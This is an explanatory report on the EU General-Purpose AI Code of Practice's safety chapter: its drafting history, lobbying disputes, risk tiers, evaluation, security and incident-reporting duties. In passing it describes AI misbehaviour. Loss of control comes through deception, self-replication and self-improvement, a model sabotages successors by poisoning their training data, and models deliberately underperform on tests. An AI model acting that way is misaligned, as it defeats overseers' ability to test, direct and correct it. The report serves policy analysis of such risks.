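# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a common safety framework for AI companies

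## What the Code is and who wrote it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all of these companies. The Safety and Security chapter is for the handful with the most advanced models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write down how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, follow that plan, and give the document to the regulator.

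### Safety frameworks before the Code

Several AI companies already had a document of this kind. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company version appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The documents have different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls them all "company safety frameworks".

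Most of these frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company promises tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy) and stronger limits on what users can get out of it. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

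The frameworks still differ greatly. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Cohere's is mostly about more immediate harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Each company chose which risks to cover, set its own thresholds and could revise both.

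### The legal basis

The AI Act made part of this compulsory. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In the Act, "providers" are the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, and "systemic risk" is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) lists the duties that Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate their models and test them adversarially, protect the models and the hardware they run on against intruders, and track and report serious incidents. The AI Office is the Commission body that organised the drafting of the Code and now enforces these rules.

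Whether a model falls under Article 55 depends first on how much computation was used to train it. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a basic arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOPs, or ten trillion trillion. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it considers the model just as capable. The experts who wrote the chapter were uneasy about the threshold. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* said they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

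Article 55 leaves open how thoroughly a company must test and how safe is safe enough. For most products, the EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission gives a mandate to a European standards body, and experts, most of them from industry, write the detailed rules. A company that follows the finished standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator must start by assuming that the company is obeying the law. Laura Caroli explains in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that lawmakers took another route here because AI safety was too young a field and twelve months was too short for the standards procedure. Article 56 of the Act therefore tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice.

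A code carries less legal weight than a standard. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in the opening objectives of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. This wording is more guarded than Caroli expected when only the first draft was out. She thought an approved code would have effects similar to a presumption of conformity, even though the law reserves that phrase for standards. She also expected formal standards to replace the Code in time. The chapter allows for this possibility, since one of its recitals (the explanatory statements before the commitments) says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards covering the same topics.

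Signing the Code mostly gives a provider an easier relationship with the regulator. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance some other way, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a likely benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign it, which is a good reason to think it could become a de facto standard, a set of rules that companies follow although no law requires that particular set.

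The commitment is also loose in other ways. A provider can sign a single chapter, as xAI did with Safety and Security, and can withdraw at any time. The European Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that breach their duties under the Act.

### The drafting

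On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited companies, academics and civil society groups to help draw up the Code, and opened a public consultation at the same time. According to Caroli, the Office had first leaned towards a closed process but changed course under public and political pressure. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September. More than two thirds of the participants were academics and individual experts. Industry made up 21 percent and the model providers themselves only 4 percent, according to the CSIS analysis. The Commission later reported that the whole process involved over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

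The participants divided into four working groups. The first handled transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three, led by nine of the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, produced the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks, including model evaluations | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
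| 3 | Technical measures to reduce the risks, including cybersecurity | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside the company, including incident reporting | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Samwald researches AI at the Medical University of Vienna. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, won the Turing Award in 2018. Schaake sat in the European Parliament for ten years before moving to Stanford. Several of the vice-chairs were among the few people already working on testing or governing advanced models. According to Commission biographies reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models, and Zacherl helped build its technical research team. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety, and Ziosi was studying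 standards for frontier AI at Oxford.

All of them had volunteered, and the AI Office paid none of them. It chose among the applicants for expertise, the ability to run a process of this size, and independence, meaning they had no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Candidates had to declare their interests. The Office also looked for geographical diversity and gender balance. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* mentions that three members of the European Parliament had raised questions about the timing of the choice and the leaders' international expertise.

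The chairs drafted the Code. Under the European AI Office's terms, participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs would "synthesise" the comments into the next version. The call urged participants to look for common ground but gave them no vote. Providers also had a series of workshops with the chairs. Caroli suspected that the frankest exchanges would take place there, leaving the large working groups "potentially less relevant". By one participant's account, comments from outside industry did have some effect. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* reports that the organisation contributed to all four groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text.

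The chairs had limited power. They could specify the Act's duties but not add to them, and in their own statement they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They also did not control which providers the chapter would cover. They repeatedly told the AI Office that they were writing for 5 to 15 providers, but only the Commission could adjust the threshold. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, would judge whether the final text was adequate.

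The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. It attracted 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December. The Commission expected the third in mid-February, but it came out on 11 March 2025. That draft contained sixteen safety and security commitments, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025); the final chapter has ten. The deadline of 2 May then passed without a Code. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and a little over three weeks before providers' duties began on 2 August.

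CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August, one day before the deadline, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Article 53, which holds the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55. The AI Board separately found the Code adequate. Neither finding makes the Code binding. The Act as it stood in 2024 also allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, which would give the code "general validity" across the Union.

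### What "one common template" could mean

The people who wrote the chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and hoped it would be a starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations for advanced AI. Claims like these conflate several things that companies could come to share, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

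The most modest is common structure and process, where every company would write a document with the same parts and take the same steps when it assesses a model. The main evidence is the final text and the frameworks that companies have published, which anyone can compare with it. METR (2025) outlined such a document and marked which headings it had derived from Measure 1.1, which lists what a signatory's framework must contain. Some of the headings rest on METR's reading of a single sentence that calls for a "high-level description" of the company's measures. Two companies could satisfy that sentence with documents of very different depth.

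A template could also set the level of danger at which a company must act and the safeguards it must then have in place. Companies start with very different levels. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind defines its first level by the additional harm to expect, "at severe scale", when people with low to medium resources use the model. The chapter's wording shows whether such levels are now uniform, and the successive drafts and lobbying papers show whether anyone tried to make them so and who objected. GovAI's later assessment, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that providers keep "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines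 and reporting formats differ. GovAI has no obvious reason to be hostile to the Code, since Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, has served as GovAI's deputy director.

Another question is conduct, meaning whether companies test their models, hold back releases and report incidents in the same way when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The text can't settle this, so the evidence has to come from what companies have done since signing and what the regulator has demanded of them. That evidence is recent. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Some of the evidence is also not public, because the chapter entitles the AI Office, but not the public, to see each signatory's unredacted framework.

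Even where companies resemble one another, the Code may not be the cause. METR found in August 2024, before the Code's first draft, that the frameworks it studied already shared capability thresholds, security measures and conditions for halting. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, separately requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A better test of the Code's influence is whether companies have adopted its detailed requirements that they would be unlikely to think of themselves. Measure 1.1, for example, requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached.

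## What the drafts and lobbying papers show

The chairs wrote three drafts before the final chapter. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is full of open questions to participants. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include notes explaining what the chairs had changed and often whose request they were answering. The notes are valuable because they also mention requests that the chairs rejected or only partly met. However, they are the chairs' own account, and they mostly refer to "providers" or "stakeholders" without naming anyone. The final chapter has no such notes, so its last changes are the hardest to explain.

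### The four versions compared

| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | 17, then called "measures" | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Risks every company must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; CBRN attacks; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; CBRN attacks; loss of control; manipulation | The same four |
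| Independent external evaluators before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | For all identified risks, unless the model is comparable to a safe one already on sale or no qualified assessor can be found | Required, with similar exemptions |
| Publication | Framework and a report on each model, with redactions | Framework, and Model Reports or similar documents | The same documents, but only where publication is necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries, on the same condition |
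| Level of security | None fixed | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 | The company sets its own goal, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |

RAND SL3 is the third of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined for protecting model weights. The chairs used it to mean protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders.

The five points changed in different ways across the versions. Publication duties shrank each time. The December draft weakened the external evaluation requirements, and the March draft strengthened them again. The fixed security level first appeared in December, remained in March and was absent from the final text.

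The falling number of commitments exaggerates how much the chairs cut, because they merged several commitments into others. Reviewing the framework, for example, was a separate commitment in the third draft and is now part of Measure 1.3. The history of this review also shows that comparing only two versions can be misleading. In the first draft, companies would check once a year whether their framework was adequate and whether they had followed it. The second draft made this roughly twice a year. After complaints about the paperwork, particularly from providers, the chairs returned to once a year in the third draft in March and dropped the separate check on whether companies had followed their frameworks. In the final text by Samwald and colleagues in July, the yearly review again covers any instances in which the company departed from its framework, and the reasons. Of the changes made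 in March, companies kept only the yearly interval, which was already in the first draft.

### The abandoned common scale

The change that matters most for a common template concerns systemic risk tiers, the measurable levels of risk that a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the first draft, the chairs asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard was already forming. In the second, they asked companies to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The table omits this requirement because it appeared in only that draft. Under it, OpenAI would have had to express its "High" threshold, and Google DeepMind its first level, in terms that a regulator could compare.

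The chairs deleted this in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted the freedom the same measure gave companies to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers compulsory only for the four listed risks, citing feedback from stakeholders. They gave two examples of what a tier might look like, but said they did not endorse the content of either. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. In the other, a model sabotaged its successors by poisoning their training data.

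The chairs dropped other tools for comparing companies at the same time. The second draft had included "key performance indicators", such as whether a company's framework was comparable "in rigor, breadth, and depth" with those of similar providers. The chairs removed these in March, saying that companies could game several of them and that some readers had mistaken them for compulsory rules. The second draft had also asked companies to help develop reporting templates that would make results from different providers easy to compare, but the third draft's documentation commitment did not include this request.

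The drafters tried to set a common scale for levels of danger but dropped it four months before the final text. They said they did this to make the draft internally consistent. Companies that wanted to keep their own thresholds clearly stood to benefit, but the chairs did not attribute the change to them in their note.

### How discrimination left the list

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company would have to assess. The second draft gave the example of models in high-stakes automated decision systems that discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. It excluded deliberate misuse.

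In March 2025 the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration", next to privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images made without consent. Under the third draft, a company had to address a risk from this appendix only if the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and the company could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it. The company did not have to set tiers for such a risk.

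The chairs also changed their description of manipulation. In December they linked it to "fundamental rights or democratic values" and mentioned election interference. In March they dropped both references and defined it as distorting people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

The chairs said they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called some of the dropped risks serious but said other rules dealt with them better, including the AI Act's requirements for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. The only change to the list that they attributed to stakeholders was restoring the name "loss of control". Their note does not mention a request to remove discrimination.

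Rights organisations objected within days. On 18 March, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The brief points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the draft was moving away from the Act's spirit on transparency and fundamental rights.

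In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations argued that the draft Code was unfit as a "standards model" because it included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis", without indicating where a company should start investigating. They also thought it departed from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which treats risks to fundamental rights as part of AI safety. The comparison was awkward for the drafters because two of them, Bengio and Privitera, had led the work on that report.

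Both sides could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which supports the chairs, but it also lists effects on fundamental rights, which supports their critics. The chairs have a good case on the first condition. A weak model that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as a strong one, and the second draft attributed this risk to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. Their appeal to other laws is less convincing, because other laws also forbid cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and the chairs kept both on the list.

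Members of the European Parliament protested in a letter to the Commission that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they believed the Act required. The civil society letter cites a 25 March report by the news service MLex that legislators had raised "great concern" about the Code. Their protest carried some weight because Parliament had helped write the Act and the chairs were already meeting its representatives during the drafting.

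The final text partly reversed this change. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every company must assess, but Measure 2.1 now requires each company to list the risks its model could pose, based on the types in Appendix 1.1, and then to analyse them and decide which are systemic. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, notes that these types include risks to fundamental rights and to society, such as harm to democratic processes. In compiling the list, the company must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. The critics therefore gained a compulsory step, but companies still decide its result, so two companies can follow Measure 2.1 properly and disagree about whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their models.

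### The companies' access and their requests

On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of the drafting. They used interviews and lobbying documents, and concluded that model providers had privileged access, mainly through separate workshops with the chairs. They also reported on a confidential paper in which Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". The groups complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

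Nobody disputes that the workshops took place, and the chairs disclosed them in the second draft, listing them with the written survey and the working group meetings as a source for the next version. With the third draft, the European Commission planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. This answered part of the complaint, but only in the last round, after the chairs had written three drafts. There was also a practical case for talking to providers separately, since only they would have to carry out the commitments and only they knew how their training runs worked. The two campaign groups wanted tighter limits on corporate influence and published their report while the text could still change, so the report was also part of the dispute.

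Unequal access matters for this question only if it changed the text. The chairs' notes record a number of requests from providers and other respondents, and they had mixed success:

- **Reports before release.** In the first draft, companies would send the AI Office their report on a model before deciding to release it. Providers feared that this would amount to needing approval. The second draft made the report due at the time of release, and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier.
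- **Identical reports.** The first draft required the report for the AI Office to be the same as the one a company used for its own decision. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then restrict internal research on risks, and the chairs removed the rule.
- **Security measures.** After complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the chairs turned its specific security measures into examples. They kept RAND SL3 as the minimum. They also turned the encouragement to aim for the next level, SL4, into a duty for companies that foresee attacks by more capable adversaries.
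- **Incident records.** The chairs received several requests to make companies keep records of serious incidents for longer. They tripled the period from 12 to 36 months.

Company arguments and later changes match most closely on publication. After the first draft, providers told the chairs that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The chairs replied in December that they had eased the duty by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The new concession was that a company could instead publish a similar document, such as the system card that many release with a model. In March the chairs went further and required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce risk. They gave the same reason the companies had, that the change would "better align with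 the AI Act".

This may be the result of successful lobbying, but the companies also had a sound legal point. Article 55 contains no duty to publish, and the chairs could not add to its duties. A careful lawyer at the AI Office could have reached the same conclusion without hearing from a company. Yet the chairs themselves described publishing these documents as common practice in the industry, and on this point the template ended up requiring less than many companies were already doing.

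### External evaluation

The companies lost most clearly on outside testing. The first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, and some respondents wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the duty could turn into a pre-approval system, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted stricter rules.

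The second draft leaned towards the providers. A provider would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. If it searched in good faith and found no suitable assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

In March the chairs reversed the default. Under the third draft, outside assessors would examine every systemic risk a company had identified, unless the company could show that the model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as another model already on sale. A company that found no assessor would have to count that as a source of additional risk when deciding whether the model was acceptable. The draft also eased some terms for companies, which would not have the duty until November 2025 and could turn down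 assessors who refused to protect their trade secrets. After release, companies would have to give researchers access through an ordinary programming interface, instead of the "non-restrictive" access the second draft had called for.

Organisations concerned mainly with safety and oversight had fought hardest for this. Nine days after the third draft came out, interface (2025), a European technology policy think tank, called the issue "fiercely contested" and argued that strict third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes. The rights groups mainly wanted to widen the list of risks, while interface wanted someone other than the company to check the results. The two demands were connected because, as the joint civil society letter noted, outside assessment would cover only the risks that companies had identified themselves. A risk missing from the mandatory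 list could therefore escape outside scrutiny as well.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, thought the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards of the first. It criticised the narrower range of risks and the apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers, but welcomed the change that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment. It also observed that the draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and international promises. If that is right, some of the later resemblance between company frameworks and the Code exists because the Code was based on what companies were already doing or had promised to do.

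The final text kept outside testing as a duty, though in an appendix and with exemptions. Some had wanted it to be voluntary. Outside testing was among the things providers had resisted most openly, so its survival is hard to reconcile with the view that their workshops let them dictate the chapter. Their access may still have helped them shape the exemptions.

### Changes without a recorded reason

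The US government entered the dispute late, in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft. By then the chairs had taken discrimination off the list, dropped the common scale for risk tiers and made publication conditional, so the letter cannot have caused any of those changes.

The American letter could in principle have influenced the changes made between April and July, when the chairs cut the sixteen commitments to ten, replaced full documents with summaries and dropped RAND SL3 as the minimum security level. So could Meta and the other providers, who had pressed for less prescriptive rules throughout. But the chairs had announced in March, before the letter arrived, that they would streamline the text further. Between April and July they also restored a check on whether companies follow their frameworks and added a duty to compile a list of risks,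 both against the companies' wishes. The loss of the fixed security level remains the strongest candidate for a late concession, because in March the chairs had answered complaints about prescriptive security rules by relaxing the methods while keeping the level.

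## What the final text makes uniform and what it leaves to each company

The final chapter contains ten commitments, nearly all of which combine a step every signatory must take with a judgement each company makes for itself. The table separates the two, using the full text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

| Commitment | What every signatory must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
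| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write it, follow it, review it at least once a year and give it to the AI Office | How much detail to include |
| 2. Identifying risks | Include four named risks and look for others | Which other risks are systemic |
| 3. Analysing risks | Test the model, estimate each risk and keep monitoring after release | Which tests and methods to use |
| 4. Accepting risks | Set criteria, add a safety margin and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | The criteria, the margin and what counts as acceptable |
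| 5. Safety measures | Use safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards |
| 6. Security measures | Protect the model from insiders and a defined type of outside attacker | Which stronger attackers to prepare for |
| 7. Model Reports | File one for each release and keep it up to date | How to justify the release |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign four roles in managing risk, with enough resources | Who fills them |
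| 9. Serious incidents | Report them to the AI Office by fixed deadlines | How much detail suits the severity |
| 10. Records and publication | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary | Whether publication is necessary |

### From the framework to the Model Report

A company begins by writing its Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, the document must contain:

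- a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and how it plans to;
- the points during a model's life at which it will run quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training, and why it chose them;
- the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers, and the reasons for them;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
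- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the document.

The company must approve this framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. It must also fully assess the model before release. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm, then gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most of these tests.

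Next, the company compares the results with its own criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule also covers development and internal use, so it applies even if the model is never put on the market.

Finally, the company files a Model Report with the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions this explanation would no longer hold. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The random choice prevents a company from sending only its most flattering examples. The report is due by release, but if the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company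 can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after release.

This sequence is the most uniform part of the chapter, and it would let a regulator look for the same information in every company's documents. The information may still be hard to compare, because Measure 3.4 lets one company estimate a risk as a probability range with an amount of damage in euros, while another calls it "moderate". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working risk management system.

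### The four risks every company must assess

Every signatory must assess the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. A model might do this by helping amateurs overcome technical barriers, or by increasing the damage a capable group could cause. The chapter describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automating the search for software vulnerabilities.

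Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists deception, self-replication and the autonomous improvement of AI systems among the possible causes. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. The final definition again mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, which the third draft had left out.

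A company with a framework as narrow as Meta's would have to add loss of control and manipulation. The list therefore removes much of companies' freedom to choose which risks they cover. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the list consists largely of traditional AI safety concerns and barely mentions fundamental rights outside manipulation. The wider list that companies compile under Measure 2.1 must draw on risks to, for example, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and non-human welfare. To decide which of these are systemic, companies consider whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

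### Fixed deadlines and a minimum attacker

The chapter is much more exact about timing. A company must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to every update, within five business days of approving it. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an updated Model Report at least every six months. The company can skip this update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

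The deadline for the first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

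The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years, up from 36 months in the third draft.

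The Code also sets a fixed minimum for security, but only in its glossary. Every company's "Security Goal" must cover non-state attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

Dropping RAND SL3 as a minimum was therefore a limited concession, since SL3 was aimed at similar attackers. The chapter just no longer ties the defence to a named external security level. An appendix lists specific security measures, and a company can replace them with others that achieve the same objectives if it explains why. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

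### Who decides what is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define systemic risk tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must set tiers for all four named risks, but can use other criteria for additional risks if tiers are unsuitable. It chooses where each tier begins and which safeguards go with it.

The company also sets its own safety margin, an allowance for error in case the tests underestimated the model or users get around its safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter gives no minimum, so one company could act while a model is still some distance from a threshold and another could wait until the model has almost crossed it.

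Each company decides how much risk it accepts, as CSET (2025) acknowledges. It can also revise its framework when it considers this appropriate, so it could raise a threshold shortly before a new model reaches it. It would have to record how and why it made the change and give the new version to the AI Office, which could then challenge the reasons. That is a real constraint, but CSET overstates it by arguing that setting the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

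Some company frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider accepting more risk because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The chapter doesn't mention these clauses. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

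The chapter is more specific about who inside a company should handle these decisions. Commitment 8 divides the work into overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One arrangement automatically satisfies the measure if it suits the model's risks. In it, a board committee or independent body oversees risk, and the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. Companies can choose another structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist, and finds that this division of responsibilities is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

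### A cyber threshold of eight hours or forty

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the companies' freedom with a partly completed framework for an imaginary AI company, based mainly on the chapter. The August version has one tier for cyber offence. A model reaches that tier when it succeeds 50% of the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

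METR's safeguards for this tier would require the company to have RAND SL3 security before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of users who want its advanced cyber abilities, monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter its inputs and outputs.

Suppose another company fills in the same template but puts its first cyber tier at forty hours, a tier that also describes a capability and is just as measurable. Both companies then build a model that succeeds half the time at challenges that take an expert twenty hours. The company with the eight-hour tier must apply its safeguards. It must also define a higher tier, because Measure 4.1 requires one that the model hasn't reached. The other company's model hasn't reached any tier, so its framework might not call for any new safeguards.

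The second company would still have to convince the AI Office that a model just below the forty-hour threshold poses an acceptable risk, but the chapter sets no number that the AI Office could use to reject its answer. The company could also keep the forty-hour threshold and delay its safeguards by requiring 80% reliability instead of 50%.

Choosing forty hours has some basis, since METR added it as a second tier in November 2025 for models that could run sophisticated attacks lasting several days. The safeguards for that tier include protection against sophisticated state attackers and access only for highly vetted users. METR kept the eight-hour tier below it, but the chapter doesn't require a company to include that lower tier.

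METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or safeguards, that the safeguards may be insufficient, and that its document may not fully comply with the Code. In November it added that it did not believe the document was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so by METR's own assessment, a company that copied the document unchanged would not meet that requirement.

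The document also shows how hard some parts of the template are to complete. In August METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, although every signatory must have one. Its CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons, because METR expected relatively few deaths from radiological weapons and thought AI could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. These arguments are reasonable, but another company could judge the risks differently and include radiological or nuclear weapons in its tier.

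GovAI published recommendations in October 2026 that would narrow the differences between companies in how they handle biological risks. Companies would link each capability threshold to named responses, and use a standard format to report how much a model helps someone trying to cause biological harm. They would also test the model versions they offer through trusted access programmes, which current evaluations cover less consistently. Some recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

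### Exemptions and publication

Several duties become lighter if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a comparison the company makes separately for each risk. The reference model must either have come onto the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full assessment, and the company must have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not introduce any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

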